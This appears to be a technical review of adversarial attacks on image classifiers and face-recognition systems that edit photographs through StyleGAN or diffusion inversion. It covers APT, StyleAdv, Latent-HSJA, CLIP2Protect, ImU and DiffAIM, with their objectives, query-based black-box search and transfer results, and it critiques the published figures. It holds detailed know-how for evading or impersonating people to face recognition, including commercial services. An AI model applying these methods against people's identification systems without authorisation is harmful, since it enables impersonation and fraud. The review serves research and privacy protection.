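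L_APT = L_pt + L_R + 0.01 · CE(c_any, C(G(w_p, n; θ*))) + 0.005 · Σ_l log(1 − D_l(G(w_p, n; θ*)))

The first two terms come from pivotal tuning. L_pt keeps the picture close to the photograph, and L_R preserves the generator's behaviour away from the pivot. The cross-entropy CE falls as the classifier C gives more probability to c_any, a wrong class drawn at random. Christensen and colleagues found that pushing the classifier towards this class was more stable than pushing it away from the right one. The last term falls as StyleGAN-XL's discriminators D_l, whose weights stay fixed, score the picture as more real.

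APT limits an image's distance from the original photograph, L_pt, instead of using a pixel bound. L_pt is LPIPS plus a tenth of the squared pixel error. APT accepts only images with L_pt ≤ d and stops once L_pt reaches d. In the researchers' trials, a limit of d = 0.2 kept the image's true class from changing. Taken literally, the stopping rule would end the run immediately if the image generated from the pivot started farther than d from the photograph, so the check presumably begins after tuning has brought the image within the limit.

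L_pt measures the distance from the photograph, so inversion error and the edit both count toward its limit. A larger limit therefore allows more inversion error as well as a stronger edit. At limits of 0.3 and 0.4, the pictures lost detail, which Christensen and colleagues attribute to poorer reconstruction.

Tuning also complicates the comparison between x_rec and x_adv. The steps that add the attack also reduce the reconstruction error, so x_adv may be closer to the photograph than x_rec is. A fair control would be an image tuned from the same pivot without the adversarial loss term. One image takes about five minutes, most of it spent generating pictures.

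### How often it works

The researchers attacked two classifiers with a reputation for robustness. PRIME-ResNet50 is a ResNet-50 trained on distorted images so that it copes with common kinds of corruption, and FAN-ViT is a vision transformer that handles unfamiliar photographs well. On 3,000 ImageNet validation photographs, three per class, APT lowered PRIME-ResNet50's accuracy from 77.1% to 57.7% and FAN-ViT's from 83.6% to 62.0%. Each model lost about a quarter of its correct answers. (One table gives 54.0% for PRIME-ResNet50, but the text and the other tables agree on 57.7%.)

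Ordinary noise attacks are far stronger against the model they target. PGD reduced PRIME-ResNet50's accuracy to 2.4%, and SSAH, which hides its noise in an image's high frequencies, reduced it to 0.7%. The next table compares success rates at what the paper calls the same perturbation magnitude. The attacks target PRIME-ResNet50, and the last two columns show how they transfer.

| Attack | PRIME-ResNet50 | ViT-L16 | RegNetX16 |
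|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 33.7% | 16.1% | 21.3% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 13.6% | 35.2% |
| PGD + APT | 100.0% | 32.0% | 65.3% |
| PGD + SSAH | 99.8% | 13.0% | 35.8% |
| SSAH | 80.4% | 0.3% | 2.4% |

APT's 33.7% is higher than the quarter that the accuracy figures imply. The two would agree if the accuracy figures also covered photographs that the model got wrong before tuning and right afterward, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

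Combining PGD with APT fools ViT-L16 on more than 27.5% of images and RegNetX16 on more than 49.0%, the rates expected if the two attacks succeeded independently. Adding SSAH to PGD gains almost nothing, so APT contributes something that the noise attacks lack. This could be the edit, or it could be flaws in the generated copy that make the classifiers less certain before PGD begins.

### What people saw

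Christensen and colleagues showed 25 people 40 attacked images and asked them to rate the realism of each from 1 to 5. The average was 3.55, but the participants did not rate real photographs for comparison. The participants also saw each original with its class name, followed by the attacked version, and said whether the class was still the same. PRIME-ResNet50's prediction changed on 14 of the 40 images, and for 13 of those most participants said the class had not changed. Most of the changed predictions were therefore classifier errors, though 40 images give only a rough estimate of the error rate.

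In a harder test, people named the class without seeing the original. They were right for 95.0% of real photographs, 90.0% of APT images, and 85% of images from a version of APT built on a diffusion model. For comparison, the researchers ran two attacks that Lin and colleagues had published in 2020. People correctly named only 12.5% of images from the attack that changes StyleGAN-XL's latent code, and 42.5% from the attack that adds pixel noise to StyleGAN-XL's reconstructions.

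Many of the reconstructions had probably lost the object before any attack. The result for pixel noise suggests this, since adversarial noise rarely stops a person from naming an object. A code attack that starts from such a reconstruction has little chance of preserving the class, so the result for code changes is weaker evidence for leaving the code unchanged than it seems.

The researchers also used FID to argue that the attacked images look like real ones. The FID between 3,000 attacked validation images and 3,000 training photographs was 23.72, compared with 25.99 for unedited validation images, so the attacked images scored closer to the training photographs than real images did. Small samples inflate FID, and the score fell to 6.62 when the researchers compared 43,000 training photographs with their attacked versions. Lin and colleagues' attacks scored much worse against the training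 photographs, at 61.62 for code changes and 92.86 for pixel noise. FID therefore separates APT from those attacks, but it is not sensitive enough to establish that APT's images are realistic.

### Errors in models that APT never saw

Christensen and colleagues also tested their images on classifiers that played no part in the attack.

| Classifier | Real photographs | Images made for PRIME-ResNet50 | Images made for FAN-ViT |
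|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME-ResNet50 | 77.1% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| FAN-ViT | 83.6% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 60.9% | 59.7% |
| MAE-ViT-H | 87.0% | 73.8% | 62.3% |
| RegNet-1280 | 83.7% | 61.3% | 53.0% |
| data2vec | 83.5% | 70.6% | 61.6% |
| ResNeXt-3 | 82.2% | 68.6% | 61.4% |
| ConvNeXt-large | 86.1% | 72.1% | 61.3% |
| ViT-L16 | 78.7% | 68.7% | – |
| RegNetX16 | 77.9% | 64.3% | – |

The images made for FAN-ViT lowered its accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and that of the seven other models by an average of 22.2. MAE-ViT-H, RegNet-1280, data2vec and ConvNeXt-large all lost more accuracy than FAN-ViT. Christensen and colleagues take such results as proof that APT transfers, but when an attack affects other models more than its target, the target's gradients may contribute little to the effect. Poor reconstructions would produce the same pattern, because they would be harder for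 every classifier to identify.

The images made for PRIME-ResNet50 show clearer signs of a targeted attack than those made for FAN-ViT. PRIME-ResNet50 lost 19.4 points, and the nine other models lost an average of 14.1. Its average probability for the right class fell by 46 points, from 69.7% to 23.4%, while no other model's fell by more than about 20. With the images made for FAN-ViT, that model's probability fell by 18 points and the others' by 16 to 25. The fooling term plainly affected PRIME-ResNet50, but these figures don't show that it affected FAN-ViT.

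### What happens without each part

A reconstruction-only control would show how many of these errors come from the reconstruction itself. The closest test in the paper is an ablation on seven displayed images, all of which fool PRIME-ResNet50 under the full objective. According to the text, only one still fooled the classifier when the researchers removed the fooling term, but according to the caption, all but one did. The text is more likely to be right, since it repeats elsewhere that images made without the fooling term fail to fool the classifier. Even a rate of one in seven would account for a sizeable share of the attack's successes, since the attack works on only a quarter to a third of images, but seven images chosen for display can't establish a rate.

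For the same pictures, the researchers used CLIP to measure how similar each photograph was to its attacked version, on a scale where 100 means identical embeddings.

| Version of the attack | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| Full APT | 91.6 ± 1.6 |
| No fooling term | 92.9 ± 1.2 |
| No reconstruction term | 87.1 ± 3.0 |
| No discriminator term | 71.0 ± 4.7 |
| Weights frozen, code optimized instead | 63.9 ± 5.1 |

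The fooling term lowers the similarity between the photograph and the attacked image only from 92.9 to 91.6 out of 100. Most of the visible difference therefore comes from imperfect reconstruction, which accounts for the other 7.1 points. Imperfect reconstruction may not cause most of the classifier's errors, though, because a classifier can react strongly to a small change.

The last row combines the damage from moving the code with the inversion error of an untuned pivot, because freezing the weights also removes the step that turns a rough copy into a close one. The researchers report that the class was lost in these pictures, which appears to confirm that attacking the code destroys the content. However, the paper gives no similarity for the pivot alone, so the attack's share of the damage is unknown.

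### Retraining on attacked images

Christensen and colleagues attacked 50,000 training images and fine-tuned PRIME-ResNet50 on the results. They then ran APT against the fine-tuned model, and its accuracy under attack was 60.2%, up from 57.7% for the original model. With 3,000 test images, this 2.5-point gain is about twice the standard error, assuming the two runs are independent. At five minutes per image, attacking the training images would take about 174 days on a single graphics card.

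Fine-tuning on PGD images lowered accuracy against APT to 51.2%, and fine-tuning on SSAH images lowered it to 54.6%. The researchers suggest that the attacks teach different kinds of robustness. These results don't show whether APT is a noise attack, because the training did little to make the model resistant to noise. Fine-tuning on PGD images raised accuracy against PGD itself only from 2.4% to 3.0%.

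### Perturbing what the reconstruction lost

StyleAdv's residual attack keeps both the code and the weights. It starts from the residual, the detail missing from the e4e reconstruction:

R = x − x_rec

A residual encoder, trained beforehand to put such detail back, converts R into a scale map s and a shift map t. Each has 512 channels at 64 × 64 positions. The generator applies them to its feature maps f at that resolution:

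f ← f · (1 + s) + t

Like inversion into the feature space F, this can place a detail at a particular position. With R unchanged, the result is an enriched copy of the photograph. Le and Carlsson then change R to a new residual R* by gradient descent on

λ_P · LPIPS(x_rec, x*) + λ_SE · ‖R* − R‖² − λ_ID · L_ID(x, x*)

where x* is the picture generated from R* and L_ID is the same identity distance as in the latent edits. As printed, the perceptual term compares x* with the reconstruction rather than the photograph, so it pulls the picture back towards the poorer copy. The paper's general definition of this term uses the photograph instead.

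The next table compares the residual attack with StyleAdv's latent edits. Ranges cover five face-recognition models. In the last two rows, a value of 1 is each model's match threshold, and the averages were calculated from the paper's rounded values.

| Measure | Residual attack | Latent edits |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.186 | 0.267 |
| Pixel error | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| Published verification success, LFW | 95.3–100% | 94.3–99.8% |
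| Published verification success, MS-Celeb-1M | 94.9–98.3% | 93.2–96.1% |
| Person still ranked first, MS-Celeb-1M | 1.7–6.5% | 3.3–8.9% |
| Distance on the model used for the attack | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Distance on the other models | 1.23 | 1.24 |

The residual attack looks better on both image quality and success, but part of its quality advantage must come from the enriched copy. The attack's pixel error is lower than the 0.052 that Alaluf and colleagues measured for plain e4e copies, although they used different photographs. Le and Carlsson don't report how closely the enriched copy matches the original photograph before the attack. They also weighted the identity term at 1 to 10 for the residual attack and 0.2 to 1 for latent edits, so the two attacks were not compared at equal effort.

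The LFW success rates are also too high. The benchmark has 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 of different people. Under the residual attack, FaceNet still accepted 282 of the same-person pairs, so the success rate is 90.6%. The published figure of 95.3% comes from dividing by all 6,000 pairs, which counts every correct rejection of two different people as a success for the attack. The same correction lowers the rates for the two versions of ArcFace only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.5% and from 99.6% to 99.3%. If Le and Carlsson calculated the rates for latent edits in the same way, their lowest LFW figure would drop from 94.3% to 88.5%.

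An identification test on LFW gives mixed evidence. The right person appeared among the first 100 of 1,674 candidates for about 7% of attacked faces, close to the 6% expected from a random order, which suggests that the attack removed nearly all identity information. But the right person's average rank was about 1,440, similar to the result for the latent edits and far worse than random. Both results can hold only if the right person ranked very near the bottom for most of the other faces, and the paper does not explain why that would happen.

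### Do these routes let noise back in?

One objection to both methods is that they may fool models with pixel-like noise rather than anything a viewer would call an edit. Small changes to a code in W can't produce most noise patterns, but weight changes could in principle produce almost any small pattern, because StyleGAN2 has about 30 million weights and a 256 × 256 colour picture has only 196,608 values. A generator's weights can also carry signals not meant for viewers. *PTW* (2023) uses pivotal tuning to embed a watermark in a generator while keeping its pictures close to the originals.

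The residual encoder works at 256 × 256 pixels, so R also has 196,608 values. ArcFace usually receives faces shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, or 37,632 values. R therefore has more than enough values for a noise attack, unless the encoder and the later layers filter the noise out. Le and Carlsson describe the residual attack as adding "invisible noise" to the image, whereas Christensen and colleagues present APT as semantic.

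APT's distance limit can't rule out noise. Noise that shifts every colour value by 8 brightness levels out of 255 has a squared error of about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. This adds 0.0004 to L_pt, a five-hundredth of the limit of 0.2. Only LPIPS could stop such noise, and it measures how visible a change is, not whether it is meaningful. A tight limit may even favour noise, because removing a mantis's eye raises LPIPS more than adding a pattern nobody notices.

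The discriminators offer somewhat more protection. Without them, image quality dropped and CLIP similarity fell to 71.0. But they learned to distinguish StyleGAN-XL images from photographs, not to detect adversarial noise. They also stay fixed while the attack follows their gradients, so the tuning can find patterns that fool both them and the classifier.

In the published examples, APT removed a mantis's eye, the text on an airship and some ropes, and it recoloured a crab's tail. Viewers can see and name these changes, but another displayed image fools FAN-ViT with no clear manipulation. A visible change also doesn't prove that the classifier responded to it, because noise may accompany the edit.

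The residual attack's distance averages 1.50 on the model used to compute it and 1.23 on the others, where latent edits reach 1.24. The residual attack therefore outperforms latent edits only on the model whose gradients it followed, as one would expect from noise fitted to that model. Le and Carlsson nevertheless describe it as more transferable than latent edits.

Their filter tests suggest that the residual attack relies on more than fragile noise, which should have lost much of its effect after filtering. They applied six treatments, including JPEG compression, blurring and added random noise, and measured the distance between the original and the protected face. For the residual attack, the average distance was 0.42 without a filter, 0.41 after JPEG compression and 0.43 after random noise.

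However, these averages do not show how many attacks survived. The paper's match thresholds range from 0.36 to 0.43, so an average of 0.42 could reflect many successes or many failures. Latent edits averaged only 0.30 after JPEG compression, below every threshold, which is hard to reconcile with their published success rates. Reconstruction flaws would also survive the filters and keep the distance high. Shapira and colleagues' filter tests on BoundStyle are more informative because they report recognition accuracy.

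Neither paper analyses spatial frequencies, and the main text on APT includes no filter test. One could test whether APT relies on fine noise by tuning the same pivot twice, with and without the fooling term, and examining the difference between the two images, which would contain the attack but little of the inversion error. Blurring both images and rerunning the classifier would then show whether the extra mistakes depend on that noise. The same comparison would work for the residual attack, with the enriched copy as the control.

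## Attacks without the target model's gradients

Companies that sell face recognition usually keep their models on their own servers, so outsiders can upload a picture and read the answer but cannot compute gradients. They can still attack in two ways. In a query attack, they send the target many slightly different pictures and use the answers to work out how to change the latent code. In a transfer attack, they compute the edit on substitute models, called surrogates.

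### Searching with labels alone

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, assume that the attacker sees only the model's top label, without any scores. Their attack, Latent-HSJA, needs two photographs. One is the source image, and the other is a target image that already has the label the attacker wants, y_trg. The pSp encoder converts them into the W+ codes w_src and w_trg. The attack then tries to

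minimize ‖w_adv − w_src‖₂ subject to F(G(w_adv)) = y_trg

The attack starts at w_trg, where the picture shows the target person, and moves the latent code as far towards w_src as it can without changing the model's label. If the attack succeeds, the final picture looks like the source person to a viewer, but the model still classifies it as the target person.

The search procedure comes from HopSkipJump (HSJA), a pixel attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020. It repeats three steps:

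1. Test points on the line between the current code and w_src, halving the interval each time, until the code lies just on the target side of the boundary where the label changes.
2. Add B small random vectors u_b to this code, one at a time, and query the model on each resulting picture. Set φ_b to +1 if the picture keeps the label and to −1 if it loses it.
3. Average the vectors, g = (1/B) · Σ φ_b · u_b, and take a step along g. This leads away from the boundary, so the next search along the line can end closer to w_src.

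The attack uses the average g in place of the gradient, and g becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions d grows. If the boundary is flat and B is much smaller than d, the cosine between g and the true direction is about √(2B/πd). With B = 100 queries, the cosine is about 0.08 for the 9,216 numbers of a W+ code and 0.02 for the 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 colour picture. Searching in W+ therefore gives a more accurate direction from the same number of queries.

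The line search also works better on codes because the midpoint between two codes usually gives a face that resembles both people, rather than the double exposure produced by averaging the pixels of two photographs.

### An early lead over the pixel attack

Na and colleagues trained two classifiers on CelebA-HQ, one to recognize 307 celebrities and the other to label faces as male or female. They then compared Latent-HSJA with the original pixel attack on 100 photographs. Each cell below gives the figure for Latent-HSJA first, then the figure for the pixel attack. Similarity is a match score from a face-recognition network, and higher is better.

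| Queries | Identity: similarity | Identity: LPIPS | Gender: similarity | Gender: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.665 / 0.538 | 0.164 / 0.313 | 0.769 / 0.546 | 0.066 / 0.484 |
| 1,000 | 0.719 / 0.569 | 0.119 / 0.287 | 0.794 / 0.621 | 0.052 / 0.340 |
| 3,000 | 0.779 / 0.663 | 0.072 / 0.187 | 0.817 / 0.724 | 0.041 / 0.181 |
| 5,000 | 0.797 / 0.728 | 0.061 / 0.132 | 0.821 / 0.780 | 0.039 / 0.122 |
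| 10,000 | 0.811 / 0.821 | 0.053 / 0.067 | 0.824 / 0.840 | 0.037 / 0.068 |
| 20,000 | 0.819 / 0.895 | 0.049 / 0.029 | 0.828 / 0.886 | 0.036 / 0.037 |

Latent-HSJA is clearly ahead up to 5,000 queries. By 10,000, the pixel attack has the better similarity score, and by 20,000 it also has the better LPIPS for the identity classifier. On the gender classifier, the two attacks end with almost the same LPIPS.

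Latent-HSJA makes little progress after the first few thousand queries. It can approach the source only through other faces, and it has to stop at the boundary. The pixel attack can keep shrinking its changes until the picture differs from the source only by a faint noise pattern. Na and colleagues suggest combining the two, running the latent search first.

However, the pixel attack's distances are measured from the photograph, while Latent-HSJA's are measured from the reconstruction G(w_src) and so leave out the inversion error. In Alaluf and colleagues' tests on CelebA-HQ, plain pSp reconstructions had an LPIPS distance of 0.17 from the original photographs and an identity similarity of 0.56. If those figures roughly hold here, Latent-HSJA would lose its LPIPS lead between 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and its similarity lead after about 1,000.

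### A success rate of 100% by construction

Latent-HSJA succeeds on every image because it starts from an image that already has the target label and rejects any step that loses it. An attack that stopped after the first query would also score 100%, but its image would still show the target person. Only the remaining distance to the source image therefore indicates how well the attack worked.

The search might have no valid starting point if the classifier labels the reconstruction differently from the original photograph, so Na and colleagues kept only photographs for which F(x) = F(G(w)). The share they discarded would have served as a reconstruction-only control, showing how often inversion alone changed the label, but the paper does not report it.

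Latent-HSJA uses an encoder instead of optimization because optimized codes can overfit to the photograph, which could make the attack fail. Tov and colleagues found that W+ codes that closely reproduce a photograph often edit badly. Latent-HSJA has to cross the whole space between two codes, so a rougher copy with a code that is easier to edit suits it better.

An attacker may not need a photograph of the target person. Na and colleagues sampled random faces from a StyleGAN trained on a different collection, FFHQ, and ran them through the identity classifier. After 1,000 queries, the classifier had matched at least one face to 183 of its 307 identities. After 80,000, it had matched at least one to 305, with more than 90% confidence for 200 of them. The classifier has to choose one of its 307 names even for a stranger, so many of these matches are weak evidence of resemblance, but they could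 still serve as starting points.

Na and colleagues also tested their attack on Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service, which recognizes more than 10,000 people, with the company's permission. Over five runs of about 20,000 queries each, the average similarity was 0.694 and the average LPIPS was 0.125, so the pictures ended farther from the source than with the researchers' own classifier. Five runs are too few to measure how robust the service is.

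Na and colleagues did not ask people who they saw in the final pictures. They acknowledge that a picture is sometimes unusable even when its code is very close to the source's.

### Makeup prompts and surrogate models

*CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) sends no queries to the target model. It is meant for people who want to post photographs without unknown recognition systems identifying them. The user describes a makeup style in words, such as "red lipstick", and the method searches for a version of that makeup that also misleads face recognition.

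The first stage closely follows pivotal tuning, with a code w_inv from e4e as the pivot and 450 tuning steps. In one example from LFW, the commercial service Face++ matched the e4e copy to its photograph with a score of 62.38 out of 100 before tuning and 98.96 after. One example can't establish an average, but it shows how much lower a recognition system may score an untuned copy.

The second stage keeps the tuned generator fixed and changes the code for 50 steps, minimizing

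L = L_adv + 0.5 · L_clip + 0.01 · L_latent

The adversarial term uses x_t, a photograph of someone else whom the edited face should match:

L_adv = D(G(w), x_t) − D(G(w), x)

D is the cosine distance between two face embeddings, computed on several surrogate models. Lowering this term moves the face towards the other person and away from the original person.

The makeup term compares two directions in CLIP's shared space for images and text:

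L_clip = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

ΔT is the direction from the word "face" to the makeup prompt, and ΔI is the direction from the photograph to the edited picture. The term is zero when the two directions match. Shamshad and colleagues compare directions because matching the picture to the prompt itself would restyle the whole image.

L_latent measures how far the code has moved from w_inv. The search can change only the vectors for layers 8 to 18, which should preserve pose, face shape and general hairstyle. Letting every layer change raised the protection rate, but the example faces looked like different people.

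### How well CLIP2Protect transfers

The experiments use four recognition models: IRSE50, IR152, FaceNet and MobileFace. Each is used in turn as the unseen target, with the other three as surrogates. For impersonation, an image counts as protected if the target model matches it to the chosen other person at a threshold that gives a 1% false match rate. The final test uses photographs of that person that were not used in the search.

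On 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs and 332 from LADN, a makeup dataset, CLIP2Protect's average success rate was 64.9%. AMT-GAN, which uses another GAN to copy makeup from a reference photograph, reached 52.8%, and the noise attack TIP-IM reached 50.1%. Success varied widely between target models. On CelebA-HQ, CLIP2Protect succeeded on 81.1% of images against IRSE50 but on only 41.7% against FaceNet, possibly because FaceNet resembles CLIP2Protect's three surrogate models least. On LADN, TIP-IM fooled FaceNet more often than CLIP2Protect did (63.5% compared with 47.9%).

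Shamshad and colleagues measured how often photographs matched the chosen person without any attack, a control that most studies of these attacks omit. The rate was 4.6% for unedited photographs and 5.7% for inverted ones, so inversion explains hardly any of the 64.9%. This is expected for impersonation, since random flaws in a copy seldom make someone resemble one particular stranger.

Such flaws are more likely to help with dodging, where the system only has to reject another photograph of the same person. Shamshad and colleagues report that CLIP2Protect succeeded in 80.4% of these cases and TIP-IM in 72.4%, but they give no figure for reconstructions alone.

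Impersonation is much harder in an identification test, where the system ranks everyone in its database. With about 500 people in the LFW database, the chosen person ranked first for 23.4% of protected faces and in the top five for 51.1%. The true owner was not ranked first in 82.2% of cases but was missing from the top five in only 58.5%, so an investigator who checked all five candidates would still find many of the owners.

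On Face++, the average match score with the chosen person rose from about 32 out of 100 for unedited photographs to about 71, compared with 64 for AMT-GAN. These scores are not success rates, and the paper doesn't relate them to a match threshold.

### Protection against picture quality

The weight on L_latent sets the balance between protection and realism. At a weight of 0.5, the code stays near w_inv, and the method protected 31.2% of images with an FID of 11.6. At the default of 0.01, it protected 76.2% with an FID of 27.8. Without the term, it protected 93.6% with an FID of 43.2. The choice of makeup had far less effect, with protection rates between 74.1% and 79.2% across five prompts.

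CLIP2Protect's pictures had a better FID than those from TIP-IM and AMT-GAN (26.6, compared with 38.7 and 34.4). They were much farther from the original photographs than TIP-IM's, however. Shamshad and colleagues measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error for colour values between 0 and 1, and higher values mean a closer match. CLIP2Protect scored 19.3 decibels and TIP-IM 33.2. These correspond to typical errors of about 28 and 6 brightness levels out of 255.

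CLIP2Protect suggests that inversion error may explain why it also scores slightly below AMT-GAN, but this is hard to reconcile with its description of the tuned reconstructions as nearly perfect. The FID results suggest that the edit causes most of the damage. Images with an FID of 11.6 already contain the full inversion error, and the FID more than doubles at the default setting, where only the edit is larger. The PSNR of the tuned reconstructions alone would help settle the question.

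Protecting one photograph takes about 70 seconds on an Nvidia A100, including 50 seconds for inversion and tuning. AMT-GAN takes less than a second per photograph but needs about 13 hours of retraining for each new target person.

### One edit for several poses

The attacks above edit a single photograph. A person in front of a camera appears from several angles, and an edit computed for the frontal view may fail when the head turns. *ImU* (An, Yao et al., 2023) studies whether one change of appearance, worn as makeup, can make a person pass as someone else from all of these angles.

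The main difficulty was inversion. Encoding photographs of turned and tilted heads with e4e produced copies with nearly upright heads and altered features. Optimization reproduced the poses better but often got the eyes wrong. Codes found separately for each photograph also need not be related, so the same change could age one copy and only redden another.

An and colleagues worked around this by using the noise inputs. In an ordinary face StyleGAN, trained on photographs cropped and rotated to one position, noise only shifts details such as single hairs. In a generator trained on photographs without this alignment, the noise at the 4 × 4 resolution determined the pose, whatever the code. They could therefore match the noise to the pose in each photograph and use the code for the rest of the face. The copies were more faithful, and applying the same change to the code altered all the views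 in a similar way.

Penalizing the Euclidean length of the change in W+ turned some faces green, because the coordinates of W+ vary on very different scales. Limiting each coordinate's change in proportion to its usual variation gave more natural results.

The digital attacks succeeded at high rates when the researchers had the target model's gradients, and usually did so with only its confidence scores. Edits made with scores alone transferred poorly from one classifier to another. In a few physical trials, people wearing makeup based on the edited pictures passed as the chosen person, including on a commercial service.

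An and colleagues made the attack easier by choosing each of the 12 attackers' targets from the 20 people whom the classifier already ranked as most likely. In a user study, every participant said that an edited face showed the attacker, but the only other option was the target person. This shows that the edit did not simply copy the target's face, but not that someone who knew the attacker would recognize them without a prompt.

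### How StyleGAN compares with diffusion

By 2024, diffusion models had overtaken *CLIP2Protect* on its own test, where it averaged 64.9%. *DiffAM* (2024), which adds adversarial makeup with a diffusion model, reports a gain of 12.98 points over earlier methods. *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (2024) presents GIFT, a stronger StyleGAN attack that inverts photographs into the feature space F.

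Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, compare these methods with their own, DiffAIM. It uses Stable Diffusion and avoids most of the inversion problem. Starting from the photograph's code x_0, it computes a series of increasingly noisy codes x_1, x_2 and so on. For each step, it then stores

z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t(x_t)) / σ_t

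where μ_t(x_t) is the model's prediction of the less noisy code and σ_t is the strength of the noise at that step. The map z_t contains exactly what the prediction missed, so running the process backwards with these maps restores x_0. Only the conversion between the picture and x_0 can lose detail. In the last 20 of 100 steps, DiffAIM adds changes that follow the surrogates' gradients.

The table gives impersonation results for the same four target models. As before, the attacks on each model use the other three as surrogates. The verification columns average the published rates over the four models. The database for the identification test contains 500 people from CelebA-HQ, plus the four people the attacks imitate.

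| Attack | Built on | Verified as chosen person, CelebA-HQ | Verified as chosen person, LADN | Chosen person ranked first | Chosen person in first five | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | pixel noise | 45.3% | 54.9% | 13.8% | 41.8% | 26.3 | 97.0 |
| AMT-GAN | another GAN | 44.9% | 60.8% | – | – | 19.8 | 43.8 |
| CLIP2Protect | StyleGAN, W+ | 61.6% | 68.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 19.5 | 54.0 |
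| GIFT | StyleGAN, F | 82.1% | 80.5% | 24.7% | 69.7% | 18.7 | 46.2 |
| DiffAM | diffusion | 75.8% | 80.0% | 27.9% | 59.9% | 15.3 | 71.5 |
| DiffAIM | diffusion | 90.0% | 82.3% | 35.0% | 84.2% | 27.7 | 15.6 |

DiffAIM leads in every column, but the type of generator does not determine the ranking. GIFT beats DiffAM in both verification tests. On LADN, GIFT trails DiffAIM by less than two points, a gap that could be due to chance with only 332 photographs. DiffAM also beats DiffAIM against two of the four models on LADN.

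The methods differ most clearly in picture quality. DiffAIM's PSNR corresponds to a typical error of about 11 brightness levels, compared with 27 for CLIP2Protect and 30 for GIFT. DiffAIM's more exact inversion probably explains part of this gap. Using a diffusion model doesn't explain it alone, since DiffAM also uses one and has the worst PSNR in the table.

Wang and colleagues apparently copied CLIP2Protect's success rates from the 2023 paper instead of running the attack again, since the numbers match to the second decimal. Their overall average for DiffAM, 77.88%, also fits the published result, as it exceeds CLIP2Protect's 64.90% by exactly the 12.98 points reported in *DiffAM*. Copying prevents researchers from making their own method look better by running a rival badly, but the procedures may differ in detail. For example, CLIP2Protect's rates are averages over five makeup styles,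 a setting that DiffAIM does not have.

The picture-quality figures are new measurements and are less favourable to the older methods. CLIP2Protect's FID is 54.0 here, compared with 26.6 in its own paper, and it now loses to AMT-GAN, which it had beaten in that paper. TIP-IM's PSNR is 26.3 instead of 33.2. Each paper's comparison puts its own method ahead of its main rivals, so a gap of a few points between two older methods is weak evidence that one is better. A different choice of photographs would probably not reverse DiffAIM's lead in FID, which is large.

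Other results are less favourable to diffusion. According to *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, diffusion attacks achieve low protection rates because the model's denoising removes some of the adversarial change. DiffAIM adds its changes again at each of the last steps, which may counteract this. In Shapira and colleagues' tests on LFW, the StyleGAN attack BoundStyle had a higher transfer score than the diffusion attack DiffPrivate. Both attacks tried to hide a person's identity instead of imitating someone, and used a single surrogate for each edit. An edit that has to fool three models at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of one, so the number of surrogates may affect transfer as much as the choice of generator.

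## How inversion error changes measured success and fidelity

Most attacks on real photographs start from an imperfect reconstruction, and few published success rates separate the errors caused by the reconstruction from those caused by the edit. Measured fidelity can also differ greatly depending on whether researchers compare the edited image with the photograph or with the reconstruction. As a result, a less accurate inversion method may seem to produce stronger attacks than a more accurate one.

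### Adding up the two changes

For L2 distance, the edit and the inversion error together limit the total change:

‖x_adv − x‖₂ ≤ ‖x_adv − x_rec‖₂ + ‖x_rec − x‖₂

Suppose the reconstruction is at a distance of 30 from the photograph, and the edit then moves the image by a distance of 10. The attacked image lies between 20 and 40 from the photograph, depending on how much the edit reverses or adds to the inversion error. If the two changes are unrelated, they are nearly perpendicular in a space of millions of pixel values, and the total distance is about √(30² + 10²) = 31.6. A researcher who measures only from the reconstruction would then report a distance of 10, although the attacked image is more than three times as far from the photograph. Measuring only from the photograph would give 31.6, without showing that the distance was already 30 before the attack.

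The same choice affects limits on the attack. If an attacked image may be at most 35 from the photograph, a reconstruction with an error of 30 guarantees the attacker only 5 of further change, while one with an error of 10 guarantees 25. If the limit is measured from the reconstruction, the attacker has the same allowance in both cases, and the extra error of the worse reconstruction isn't counted. APT limits the distance from the photograph, while BoundStyle limits only the change in the code.

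LPIPS does not obey the sum rule in its standard form, which Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, write as

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) · Σ_ij ‖ w_l ⊙ (x̂_ij − ŷ_ij) ‖²

Here x̂_ij and ŷ_ij are the two images' normalized feature vectors at position (i, j) of layer l, H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and w_l holds weights fitted to human judgements. LPIPS sums squared distances, so the value for two successive changes can exceed the sum of their separate values. For example, two steps of length 1 in the same direction each have a squared length of 1, but the combined step has a squared length of 4. If a reconstruction has an LPIPS of 0.20 from the photograph and the edited image has an LPIPS of 0.05 from the reconstruction, the LPIPS between the photograph and the edited image can reach (√0.20 + √0.05)² = 0.45 instead of 0.25.

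Taking the square root of LPIPS restores the triangle inequality. Laidlaw and colleagues use this form, and *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) likewise treats the unweighted version as a Euclidean distance between feature vectors. Before adding published LPIPS values, readers need to know which form the researchers used.

An optimizer can also exploit LPIPS itself. Kettunen and colleagues pulled each of 30 photographs towards an unrelated picture, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no higher than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked completely different from the originals and were on average about 16 times as far from them in pixel distance as the noisy copies. Conversely, barely visible changes raised LPIPS to about three times the average distance between different photographs. *R-LPIPS* (2023) confirms this second weakness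 with changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value.

StyleAdv and APT both include LPIPS in their objectives, so they also search for images that score well on it. Kettunen and colleagues found their extreme cases by changing pixels freely, and the generator probably can't produce most of them. Still, a low LPIPS is weaker evidence of similarity when the attack optimized for it.

### One attack, two inverters

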